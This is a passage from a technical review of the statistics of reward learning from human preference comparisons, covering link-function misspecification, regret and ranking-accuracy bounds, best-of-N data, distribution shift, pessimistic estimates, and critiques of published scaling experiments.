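The first part, the embedding loss, is an approximation error that comes from merging responses that people distinguish, and it shrinks as the embedding gets richer. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how badly a scalar reward fits the choices that remain after merging.

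Dong and colleagues use the cycle above as an example, with two binary features for each response. The first feature has the same value for A and C, so an embedding that contains only that feature can't distinguish them. Since B loses to A and beats C with the same probability, every p̃ is 1/2. A flat reward fits this perfectly, so all the loss is embedding loss. With both features, the embedding preserves the whole cycle, so the embedding loss is zero and all the loss is agreement cost. The total loss is 0.038 in both cases. This is lower than 0.057 because they draw the two responses independently, and a third of the draws pair a response with itself.

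Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the total. For any γ between 0 and 1/2,

excess loss ≥ 2E[(p − p̃)²] + ½ℓ²C, where ℓ = log((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here C is the weighted probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each step has probability p̃ of at least 1/2 + γ. Cycles that contain a lopsided comparison get less weight. The theorem covers rewards whose predictions for each pair are no more lopsided than p̃. The first term cannot increase when the embedding is replaced by a richer one that keeps every distinction the coarser one makes. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on C that cannot decrease, though this does not guarantee the same for C itself.

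In the example with γ = 1/6, the theorem gives a bound of 0.037 for one feature and 0.012 for both, while the real minimum stays at 0.038. The bound is valid, but it doesn't show that the richer embedding is worse. When embeddings are nested, the richer one never raises the best achievable loss, because any reward computed from the coarser embedding can also be computed from the richer one.

This makes their experiments harder to interpret. They used simulated choices, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues, with text embeddings from two pretrained models. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as expected, but the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the embeddings are nested, a rising total must come from rewards that don't reach the minimum for their embedding.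 For direct preference optimisation, for example, they averaged the rewards implied by a fixed policy instead of fitting new ones. Estimation error can still give a developer with limited data good reason to prefer a smaller embedding.

If preferences are smooth, so that each annotator's reward changes by at most Ks^β over a distance s, then an embedding that merges responses no more than s apart changes any pooled choice probability by at most Ks^β/2. An embedding that merges only near-identical responses therefore cannot hide a strong cycle among very different ones.

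### The wrong link function

The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability. The older Thurstone model uses the cumulative normal distribution Φ instead of the logistic function σ, so people prefer x to x′ with probability Φ(r(x) − r(x′)). Suppose people follow the Thurstone model with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 0, and a developer fits the logistic model to equally frequent comparisons of all three pairs. The true gaps of 0.5 and 2 become fitted gaps of 0.82 and 3.89. The change in scale matters little, but the larger gap has also grown from 4 to 4.7 times the size of the smaller one.

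Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards still rank the options correctly if every pair is equally common and each option's value to the chooser is its reward plus independent noise with the same distribution for all options, under a mild condition on the noise. This includes the Thurstone model, where the noise is normal. More generally, under any strictly increasing link function, options with higher rewards have higher win rates against the same opponents, and the fitted rewards have the same order as the win rates.

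The learned order can be wrong, however, when options are compared with different opponents. Suppose A has a reward of 3, B of 3.2, D of 1.6 and C of 0. People follow the Thurstone model, and annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The logistic model fits each pair exactly, with a gap of 6.6 between A and C and gaps of 2.85 for the other two pairs. This puts B 5.7 above C, so the model wrongly ranks A above B. At wide gaps, the lower-reward option wins much less often under the Thurstone model's normal distribution than under the logistic function, so the logistic model overestimates the one wide gap relative to the two narrow ones.

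A developer can estimate the link function instead of choosing it in advance. Yamasaki (2026) does this in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* by alternating between fitting players' scores with the current link function and fitting the best non-decreasing link function to the current scores. The training error never rises, but after the first round the score-fitting step may no longer be convex, so the procedure can miss the best fit. The estimated function can also be flat in places, which gives tied predictions for players with different scores, so Yamasaki ranks players by Borda count. In tests on simulated matches and on football, baseball and tennis results, the method could improve both predictions and rankings. It can't recover a reward when the choices contain cycles, because it still gives each player a single score, whichever non-decreasing link function it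 fits.

### What remains of the rates

Most of the theory still applies if r° replaces the true reward as the target. Suppose both inputs in each pair are independent draws from the data distribution, and r° has a range of at most R. Let u° be the gap under r° and v the gap under another function f. With ψ(t) = log(1 + e^t) as before, the excess loss of f over r° is

E[ψ(v) − ψ(u°) − p(v − u°)].

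The difference v − u° equals h(x) − h(x′), where h = f − r°. By the balance condition, E[(p − σ(u°))(h(x) − h(x′))] = 0, so replacing p with σ(u°) doesn't change the excess loss. The excess loss is therefore E[KL(σ(u°), σ(v))], as it would be if people followed the Bradley-Terry model with reward r°. The curvature inequality, the centring identity and the quadratic penalty for approximation error still apply.

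The likelihood proof doesn't, because it needs the real choice probabilities to be those of the target reward. Bernstein's inequality can take its place. On any one comparison, the losses of f and r° differ by at most |v − u°|. By the curvature inequality, the variance of this difference is at most 2/σ′(R) times the excess loss Δ. For a fixed f with range at most R, the chance of fitting n independent comparisons at least as well as r° is then at most

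e^(−nΔ/c), where c = 4/σ′(R) + 8R/3.

For N candidates, the excess loss of the best-fitting one is at most of order c·(log N)/n. The error still falls as 1/n for a fixed class, but the bound on the mean squared distance to r° now contains 1/σ′(R)² instead of 1/σ′(R), which makes the bound about 150 times larger at R = 5. Balancing this estimation error against ε² gives the same exponent as before, 2β/(2β+d), where β is now the smoothness of r°. No estimator can guarantee a better exponent, because choices that do follow the Bradley-Terry model are a special case.

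Independence requires a new annotator for each comparison, or at least very many annotators. If ten people drawn at random from a population split evenly between two groups make all the comparisons, the share of annotators from one group has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. More comparisons from the same ten people would bring the fitted reward closer to a target that describes those ten, not the population.

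The rate also requires r° to be smooth. Let b(x) be the real win rate of x against a random opponent. The balance condition is G(r°(x)) = b(x), where G(t) = E[σ(t − r°(x′))]. G has derivatives of every order, and its slope is at least σ′(R) over the range of r°. It therefore has a smooth inverse, so r° is as smooth as b, though the constant K for r° can be larger. If every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of smoothness β and the same K, then b also has smoothness β. Pooling annotators can even make b smoother than their individual rewards. Suppose each annotator accepts answers up to a personal length limit and rejects longer ones. Each person's reward jumps at their limit, but if the limits vary smoothly across people, b has no jump.

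This argument fails if the distribution of opponents changes abruptly with x. In the example with two groups, the fitted gap between B and C was 1.05 with one choice of pairs and 2.95 with another. If a developer used one choice for some prompts and the other for very similar prompts, r° would jump between the two sets of prompts even if people's preferences were the same for both. The rates for smooth rewards would then not apply.

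## How much reward error can rankings and policies tolerate?

Developers mostly use a reward model to rank responses or to pick one, so an error in the rewards does harm only if it changes the order. Suppose A has a true reward of 2 and B a true reward of 1. Errors of 0.6 in both rewards can leave A first, as with fitted rewards of 2.6 and 0.4, or put B first, as with 1.4 and 1.6. We assume again that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward r.

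### Regret

For a given prompt, let x\* be the option with the highest true reward r and x̂ the option with the highest fitted reward. Regret is the average of r(x\*) − r(x̂) over prompts, which is the average true reward a developer loses by picking x̂ instead of x\*.

Let e = r̂ − r be the error of the fitted reward. Since r̂(x̂) is at least r̂(x\*),

r(x\*) − r(x̂) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x\*).

An error that is the same for every option cancels, so only the error after centring within each prompt matters. Call its mean square V. If every option makes up at least a share q of the data for its prompt, then e(x̂)² + e(x\*)² is on average at most V/q. The squared difference between two errors is at most twice the sum of their squares, and therefore

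regret ≤ √(2V/q).

For two equally common options, the bound on regret is 2√V, and some rewards reach it. Suppose the true rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, and the fitted rewards are both almost zero, with the worse option's very slightly higher. Then V is 0.01 and the regret is 0.2.

At the minimax rate, V is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)), so the regret is at most of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). With β = 2 and d = 10, this bound shrinks as n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many comparisons. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) cites a proof by Yang that no classifier can guarantee a better exponent from smoothness alone. This limit also applies to reward models, because choosing between two fixed options is a classification problem in which the prompt is the input and the person's choice is the label.

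### When the best option is clearly better

The square root comes from near-ties, where a small error is enough to change the pick. If most prompts have a clear winner, regret falls faster. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition with a parameter a between 0 and 1. For any alternative to the best option and any t below 1/2, the share of prompts on which the best option wins with probability at most 1/2 + t must be no more than

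c·t^(a/(1−a)).

Near a tie, the better option's winning probability exceeds 1/2 by about a quarter of the reward gap. The condition therefore also limits how often the margin, here the reward gap between the best and second-best options, is below t. It barely restricts small margins when a is near 0 and almost rules them out when a is near 1. When a = 1/2, the share of prompts with a margin below t is at most a constant times t.

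Theorem 2.5 of Luo and colleagues bounds regret by a constant times V^(1/(3−2a)), or V^(1/3) without the margin condition. The table compares this exponent with those in the square-root bound and in Audibert and Tsybakov's classical Lemma 5.2, restated in the same parameter. Because V is small, a larger exponent gives a tighter bound.

| a | Largest share of prompts with a margin below 0.1, if the constant is 1 | Luo and colleagues, 1/(3−2a) | Square-root bound | Audibert and Tsybakov, 1/(2−a) |
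|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 46% | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| 1/2 | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 0.1% | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

The published power is worse than the classical power for every a below 1. For a below 1/2, it is also worse than the square-root bound, which needs no margin condition.

The loss comes from one step in the proof. With two options, we can split the prompts at a margin of t. On prompts with a smaller margin, a wrong pick loses at most t in reward, so these prompts add at most about t·t^(a/(1−a)) = t^(1/(1−a)) to the regret. On the other prompts, a wrong pick requires an error of more than t in the gap, which happens on at most about a V/t² share of prompts. Luo and colleagues count each such mistake as losing the full reward range. Setting t^(1/(1−a)) equal to V/t² gives their power.

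But a wrong pick never loses more reward than the error in the gap. If errors of t or less count as zero, the average error is at most about V/t. Replacing V/t² with V/t gives the power 1/(2−a).

With three or more options, the model may pick the third-best and lose far more reward than the margin. The published proof does not cover this case. Luo and colleagues' theorem remains true, because Audibert and Tsybakov's argument, which applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to prompts with small margins, still gives 1/(2−a).

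Even the classical power is not always the best possible because, as Audibert and Tsybakov point out, it uses only the average squared error. If large errors are exponentially unlikely at every input, they obtain regret of order n^(−β/((1−a)(2β+d))). They prove that this is optimal when aβ/(1−a) is at most d and the inputs have a density bounded away from zero. For a = 1/2, β = 2 and d = 10, the four analyses imply very different benefits from more data.

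| Analysis | Exponent of n in the regret bound | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Theorem 3.9 | 1/14 | 16,384 times |
| Square-root bound with the minimax rate for V | 1/7 | 128 times |
| Classical power with the minimax rate for V | 4/21 | 38 times |
| Audibert and Tsybakov, control at every input | 2/7 | 11 times |

At a = 1/2, Luo and colleagues' power equals the square-root power, so the whole gap between the first two rows comes from their slower rate for V. The last row applies to estimators that fit a polynomial around each input. The network bounds derived so far control only an average error, so they don't justify that row's rate for a reward model. If every prompt's margin is at least some fixed positive number, Audibert and Tsybakov show that the regret can fall exponentially in n, because the pick is right once the error is below that number.

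Luo and colleagues also simulated unclear preferences by replacing the choice probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share replaced, which they take as support for the margin condition. But the test rewards, and so the margins, stayed the same. The experiment shows that near-random labels carry little information about the reward, which would be true at any margin.

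### Ranking accuracy

When a developer needs a whole ranking, the relevant measure is accuracy, the chance that the fitted reward puts two random responses to the same prompt in the right order. Pukdee and colleagues start from the fact that the order is right whenever the error in the reward gap is smaller than the gap itself. For any k, a wrong order therefore requires either a true gap below k or an error of at least k. The mean squared error in gaps is 2V for independent draws, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

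accuracy ≥ P(gap ≥ k) − 2V/k².

If V is 0.01 and 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, accuracy is at least 82%.

Their Theorem 6.8 replaces V with a bound computed from the training pairs. It uses a quantity λ, called connectivity, which extends the spectral gap from a table of separate scores to any class of reward functions. For any two functions in the class, take the mean squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs, and divide it by the variance of their difference on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio. The theorem states that

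accuracy ≥ P(gap ≥ k) − D·M/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and M measures the capacity of the class relative to n. M comes from uniform convergence and falls no faster than 1/√n, so the bound has the same weakness as Luo and colleagues' bound on the reward error.

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues first changed the margins between rewards by replacing each true reward with its rank, which keeps the order but spaces the rewards evenly. Accuracy rose substantially when samples were small, and the advantage shrank as comparisons accumulated.

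They then changed which responses appeared as losers. Choosing only very bad or only very good losers reduced connectivity and accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. In a third experiment, they chose the distribution of losers to maximise connectivity. This helped only when the true rewards were widely spread. When all the gaps between rewards were small, better connectivity could not make up for them.

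Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real preference data. They trained linear rewards on a language model's frozen embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets, and tested all the rewards on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The test labels came from another reward model.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
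| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Results were better on SHP than on the first two data sets despite its smaller margins, which fits its higher connectivity. However, they were also slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF than on HH-RLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. The margins are also computed from the fitted rewards, which can be wrong. Four data sets are too few to test the theory, so these results can only illustrate it.

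High pairwise accuracy doesn't ensure low regret. Suppose a model ranks 200 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 199 of the 19,900 pairs are in the wrong order, so accuracy is 99%, yet the model picks the worst response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that no bound on regret in terms of pairwise error holds for all problems. It also shows that pairwise error and squared reward error are not comparable in general. Doubling every reward preserves the order but can make the squared error arbitrarily large, while tiny reward errors can reverse the order of many nearly tied responses.

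### Comparisons with the best of N responses

Developers often create preference data by generating N responses to a prompt and pairing the best with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how N changes the fitted reward. In the simplest version, the losing response is drawn from the same language model, independently of the N candidates.

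Let F(x) be the share of the model's responses that are worse than x. When each single response is rare, the best of N equals x about N·F(x)^(N−1) times as often as an ordinary response does. As before, the target reward is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is

(N − 1)·log F(x) plus a constant.

Every margin therefore grows in proportion to N − 1. The margin between responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles is 0.69 for N = 2 and 10.4 for N = 16. Because the target depends only on percentiles, it keeps the order of the true rewards but not their sizes. More data of this kind improve the ranking, but the mean squared error from the true reward does not go to zero.

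Pukdee and colleagues' claim that the larger margins make connectivity exponentially small in N is too pessimistic for independent losers. Their lower bound on connectivity does shrink exponentially, but their upper bound contains a term that doesn't depend on N. Suppose the test responses come from the same language model as the losers, and let h be the difference between two reward functions. Because the winner and loser are independent, the mean square of h(winner) − h(loser) is at least the variance of h over losers, which is half the mean squared difference in h on test pairs. The mean squared error in reward gaps on test pairs is therefore at most twice that on training pairs, for any N.

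The larger drawback of a high N is lost curvature. The class's reward range must grow in proportion to N for the class to contain the target, and the constant D in the accuracy bound depends on that range. As N grows, the tolerated squared error grows only as N², while the curvature σ′ at the widest gap shrinks exponentially.

Connectivity falls sharply when developers pair the best of N responses with the worst. With N = 16, the middle half of the language model's responses supplies only about 1% of the winners and 1% of the losers, compared with 50% of each for N = 2, so the comparisons provide little information about average responses.

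In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs on, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points better than N = 8. With real prompts and responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 option needed half as many generated responses. Smaller N never overtook larger N in these experiments with real data.

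The paper concludes that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce. Whether they should depends on how much effort it takes to find the best response. The paper estimates that a knockout tournament takes about log₂ N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses has 15 comparisons, so finding 2,048 winners would take 30,720 human judgements, against 8,192 for the data set with N = 2. The advice holds if people can pick out the best candidate at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

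With this target, the margin between two responses grows with the share of the language model's output that falls between them, so generating more responses in that range should enlarge the margin. For safety data, the paper recommends generating more mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. On a data set of harmful and harmless responses, giving more weight to low-scoring responses raised accuracy, and giving more weight to high-scoring ones substantially reduced it.

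### When a policy leaves the data

The mean squared reward error is an average over the data distribution, but a policy trained on the fitted reward may choose responses that are rare in the data. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1. They make up 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of the data. The model scores A and B correctly. Annotators compared C only four times, always with A, and C happened to win three times. The best fit puts C's reward log 3 above A's, so the model gives C a score of 2.1, which is 3.1 too high. The mean squared reward error is only 0.0096 because C is so rare, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring response chooses C, whose true reward is 2 lower than A's.

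A single response like C has only a 0.6% chance of being this lucky. With 100 such responses, the chance that at least one is this lucky is about 46%, and picking the highest score favors the lucky ones.

Li and colleagues measure distribution shift by a restricted chi-squared divergence. Let P be the distribution of inputs under the policy and P₀ the data distribution. For a class of functions 𝓕,

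χ²(P, P₀) = sup E_P[f]²/E_P₀[f²] − 1,

where the supremum runs over f in 𝓕. If the reward error e belongs to 𝓕, its average under the policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root mean square on the data. For a policy that always picks C, and with no restriction on f, 1 + χ² is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The bound on the average error is then √(1,000 × 0.0096) = 3.1, exactly the actual error.

Restricting f to smooth functions, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't make the divergence smaller when the input space is continuous. Their class includes every function whose derivatives are small enough. Multiplying f by a small constant doesn't change the ratio, so even a very sharp smooth spike belongs to the class once it is scaled down. Smooth functions can approximate any function with a finite mean square, so the restricted divergence equals the ordinary one. This divergence can still be much smaller than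 the largest ratio of the two densities, which other analyses use.

### Evaluating a policy with a learned reward

Theorem 4.6 of Li and colleagues concerns off-policy evaluation, which estimates the expected total reward of one policy from data that another policy generated. The policy acts for H steps. For each step, there are K recorded state transitions and n comparisons. Let γ be the smoothness of the expected future reward as a function of the current state and action. Up to logarithms, the expected error of the estimate is at most of order

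H·κ₁·(K^(−γ/(2γ+d)) + √(D/K)) + H·(κ₁ + κ₂)·n^(−β/(2β+2d)).

Here κ₁ is the sum over steps of √(1 + χ²), where χ² compares the policy's inputs with those in the transition data, and κ₂ is the same sum for the comparison data. The two mismatches add rather than multiply. The exponent of n is half the one in the paper's Theorem 4.4, because the error of an average is proportional to the square root of V. Some printed exponents use the number of reward features instead of d, which is correct only if the features are known or easy to learn.

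Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation from comparisons can be as efficient as evaluation with observed rewards, for which the error is of order K^(−γ/(2γ+d)). For the last term to be no larger, ignoring the κ factors, n must be at least

K^((γ/(2γ+d))·((2β+2d)/β)).

With β = γ = 2 and d = 10, this is K^(12/7), so 100,000 transitions require about 370 million comparisons. If the reward has smoothness 20 and depends on only two known features, about 37 comparisons are enough, constants aside. A small preference data set therefore suffices only if the reward is much simpler than the rest of the problem. The count in the first example is so high partly because the penalty for approximation error in Theorem 4.4 is linear. With the minimax rate for V, that example needs only about as many comparisons as transitions.

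The result also requires the comparisons to cover the inputs that the policy visits, or κ₂ will be large. Every comparison must include the reference option, because evaluation depends on the level of the rewards. Adding 1 to the reward at every step, for example, raises the total by H. Choosing among responses to one prompt depends only on the differences between their rewards.

### Pessimistic estimates

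A pessimistic method lowers each fitted reward by an amount w(x) that reflects its uncertainty, then picks the option x̃ with the highest lowered score. Suppose every fitted reward is within w(x) of the true one. The lowered scores then never exceed the true rewards, and

r(x\*) − r(x̃) ≤ r(x\*) − (r̂(x\*) − w(x\*)) ≤ 2w(x\*).

Only the uncertainty about the best option matters. Errors at poorly covered options can be huge, but they come with large deductions.

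In the example with A, B and C, the fitted gap of 1.1 in favour of C is based on four comparisons and has a standard error of about 1.15. Subtracting two standard errors puts C 1.2 below A. C's score is still too high, since its true value is 2 below A, but it is low enough that the method picks A and has no regret.

Lee and colleagues describe the difference in terms of coverage. Their bound for picking the highest-scoring option depends on the rarest option that some reward function in the class would rank first, while their bound for a pessimistic policy depends only on how common the best option is. In the example, the inverse frequencies are 1,000 for C and 1.7 for A.

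Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), prove that the two methods can perform very differently even for a linear reward. In their four-action example, the pessimistic method succeeds, but picking the action with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Luo and colleagues attribute this failure to actions that the comparisons almost never include. When the data cover the best policy adequately, the pessimistic method achieves the minimax rate for regret up to a constant.

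Pessimism also protects against missing data when decisions span several steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) assumes only that the recorded human behaviour covers the optimal policy. Its regret bound has the same dependence on n as the bound for pessimistic learning from observed rewards, but is larger by a factor of order |𝒜|·e^H, where |𝒜| is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. The e^H factor comes from learning rewards from choices, and pessimism doesn't remove it. For ten steps, it is about 22,000.

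For large models, calculating w(x) for every response is impractical. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) instead uses a maximin objective, which trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still explains the comparisons well. Its guarantee also needs coverage only of the policy against which the trained policy is judged. The paper measures this coverage relative to a baseline policy, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

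Any pessimistic method needs a credible measure of uncertainty, and the theoretical bounds for networks are far too loose to provide one. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive an error bound that a developer can compute from the data and the fitted weights, and propose keeping the weights within the region that the data cover. The bound falls as √(W/n) for W weights and n comparisons. But it requires every direction in the space of weights to affect at least one recorded comparison, and n comparisons can determine at most n directions, so the condition fails with a million adjustable weights and 8,000 comparisons, as in *OR Else*. The bound also requires the reward to have bounded second derivatives in the weights, and ReLU networks don't meet this condition because they have kinks.

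## Do trained reward models follow the predicted rates?

A direct test of the predicted exponent would fit networks to data sets of several sizes, choose the best network size for each, and measure the mean squared reward error against a known true reward. On logarithmic axes, the error should fall along a straight line with slope −2β/(2β+d). Most published experiments measure something else, such as regret or the loss on new comparisons, and few vary only the number of comparisons.

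### A simulation with a known reward

Luo and colleagues simulated choices from a known reward, but always with the same number of comparisons. An input s has ten coordinates between 0 and 1, and there are two options with opposite rewards,

r(s, a₁) = 2 sin(4 Σⱼ wⱼ sin(sⱼ)) and r(s, a₀) = −r(s, a₁),

where the weights wⱼ are random. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each run 50 times. As noted earlier, regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, with a broad optimum in between.

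This curve covers a single n, so it doesn't test the exponent, which describes how the error changes with n. Rates of n^(−1/7) and n^(−2/7) would both be compatible with it. The broad optimum suggests that developers needn't know β and d exactly to choose a good size. The optimum is also far from the size in the theorem, which has a width of about a million for β = 2.

The simulated reward is much easier to learn than the worst ten-dimensional reward. It adds up ten functions of one coordinate each and applies a sine to the total. Schmidt-Hieber's theory of composed functions gives such a reward an exponent of at least 4/5, even if each function has only β = 2, compared with 2/7 for a general ten-dimensional reward. So varying n in this simulation would not have shown how the rate depends on dimension.

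The experiment with blurred labels comes closer to varying n. If a share m of the labels is random on average, people prefer the first option with probability (1 − m)σ(u) + m/2, where u is the reward gap. This probability changes with u only 1 − m times as fast as it would with clean labels, so near a tie each comparison carries (1 − m)² times as much information. With m = 0.8, the 16,384 comparisons carry about as much information as 655 clean ones near a tie, and less for wide gaps. The higher regret is consistent with a much smaller data set. But the network had the same four layers of 64 units at every noise level, and regret isn't squared reward error, so this experiment doesn't give an exponent either.

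### Real text with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 runs on real text. Six language models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the other three, answered prompts from two public data sets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Scores from an existing reward model, called the gold reward model, served as the true rewards. A simulated annotator, used instead of people, picked the response with the higher gold score with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two scores. Raising k from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The learned reward models were mostly small feedforward networks on fixed embeddings, much as in the paper's theorem.

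The training sets contained 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 comparisons. Each reward model picked one of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the measured outcome was the gold score of its picks. Over this eightfold range, the reward error should shrink by a factor of 1.8 if the exponent is 2/7 and by 1.35 if it is 1/7. The gold score can't be used to tell which exponent is right, because it depends only on which response the reward model ranks first.

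Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's score serves as the reward. The classifiers did better at all four data sizes and improved more steadily as data were added, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. So for picking responses, robustness to wrong labels may matter more than a good estimate of the reward gaps.

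In the same experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt pairs, which compare responses to different prompts, picked better responses than those trained on as many same-prompt pairs. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked ones or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a lot. With the best and worst, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Two random responses to the same prompt had gold scores about as close as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the benefit could extend to ordinary data collection.

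However, the simulation partly assumes this result. The simulated annotators' error rate depends only on the gap in gold scores, so a wider gap always makes the choice easier. People may find it harder to compare a recipe with a proof than to compare two proofs. The gold scores may also not be comparable across prompts. If the gold model learned only from same-prompt pairs, its scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, and some of the wide cross-prompt gaps come from these constants rather than from quality. Only an experiment with human annotators could show how much of the benefit remains.

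### Reward gained by optimisation

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, varied n much more widely, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 candidate responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each n, they recorded the average gold score at the number of candidates that made it highest.

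This peak score grew roughly as a + b√(log n). The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for the smallest reward model. In the noisy case, the labels were drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and 34% of them differed from the noiseless labels.

| Function of n | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log n) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log n | 0.990 | 0.954 |
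| √n | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| n | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to n or √n, but for this model they can't distinguish √(log n) from log n. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, √(log n) fits significantly better than log n.

The square root of a logarithm comes from picking the largest of many random numbers. The theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues gives every response an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation s. Because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, a policy can do no better than pick the best of those it has information about. Its expected gain over an average response is at most

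s·√(2·min(KL, log(1 + 2qn))),

where KL is the permitted divergence from the original policy and q is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If q = 1 and the policy may move as far as it likes, the bound is 3.8s for 600 comparisons and 5.2s for 300,000. For developers, the practical advice is to let the permitted divergence grow only in proportion to log n, since beyond that the policy mostly exploits errors in the reward model.

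This model doesn't include smoothness, so a comparison provides no information about any response outside that comparison, however similar. The trained networks had to score new responses to new prompts, so the good fit doesn't show that they work as the model describes.

The experiment also doesn't contradict the rates for smooth rewards. Under those rates, the gold score approaches a ceiling, with a shortfall that shrinks as a power of n, and none of the four fitted functions has this form. For β = 2 and d = 10, the regret bound shrinks as n^(−1/7). If the score followed a − b·n^(−1/7) exactly at the ten data sizes used for the smallest model, the √(log n) curve would still fit it with an R² of 0.994, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. The score must have a ceiling, because with at most 8,192 candidates no reward model can do better than always picking the one with the highest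 gold score.

The researchers could use the gold scores to test the exponent directly. With about a million scored test responses, they could centre the learned and gold scores within each prompt and compute the squared error between them at every n. Over a 500-fold range of n, the error should shrink by a factor of 5.9 if the exponent is 2/7 and by 2.4 if it is 1/7. This test would work only for the runs with noisy labels, because the best-fitting score gaps are infinite when the better response always wins.

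### Loss and accuracy on new comparisons

Loss on new comparisons is closer to reward error, because its excess over the true reward's loss is the average divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. But to estimate an exponent, a researcher has to subtract the true reward's loss, which is unknown. The highest achievable accuracy is also unknown.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* gives an early example from 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits the accuracy of reward models on helpfulness comparisons by

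accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(n/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters. If the logarithms are natural, doubling n adds about one percentage point. A logarithm can't describe accuracy forever, because it would eventually exceed 100%. But over a limited range, it looks much like a power law that slowly approaches a ceiling.

Suppose the accuracy is really A − C·n^(−a) for some ceiling A. Its slope against log n is then a times the distance left to the ceiling. For a model with 100 billion parameters, setting the slope to 0.015 and the accuracy to 0.72 at n = 80,000 gives a = 0.015/(A − 0.72).

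| Ceiling A | Implied exponent a | Implied dimension d if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 17 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 44 |

The last column assumes that the lost accuracy is proportional to the squared reward error. This is reasonable if errors are about equally large everywhere and near-ties aren't unusually common. An error of size e then reverses only pairs with a reward gap below about e, and each reversal lowers accuracy in proportion to the gap. Since nobody knows the ceiling, the measurement is compatible with almost any plausible dimension. The formula also did not hold on a second preference data set, where accuracy changed abruptly between models of different sizes.

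Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, training language models on up to 1.5 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each prompt, their model predicts a separate Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 chatbots. The loss on 41,507 new votes fell as the data and the model grew, which they describe as a power law. The model's inputs are prompts without responses, so even a precise exponent would give the rate for a different function from the one a reward model learns.

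The exponent can be estimated without knowing the floor, L. If the loss is L + C·n^(−a), each doubling of n produces a drop in loss that is smaller than the previous drop by a factor of 2^a. This factor is 1.22 for a = 2/7 and 1.10 for a = 1/7, and would be exactly 1 if the loss fell logarithmically with n. Distinguishing these cases takes many doublings and precise measurements of the loss.

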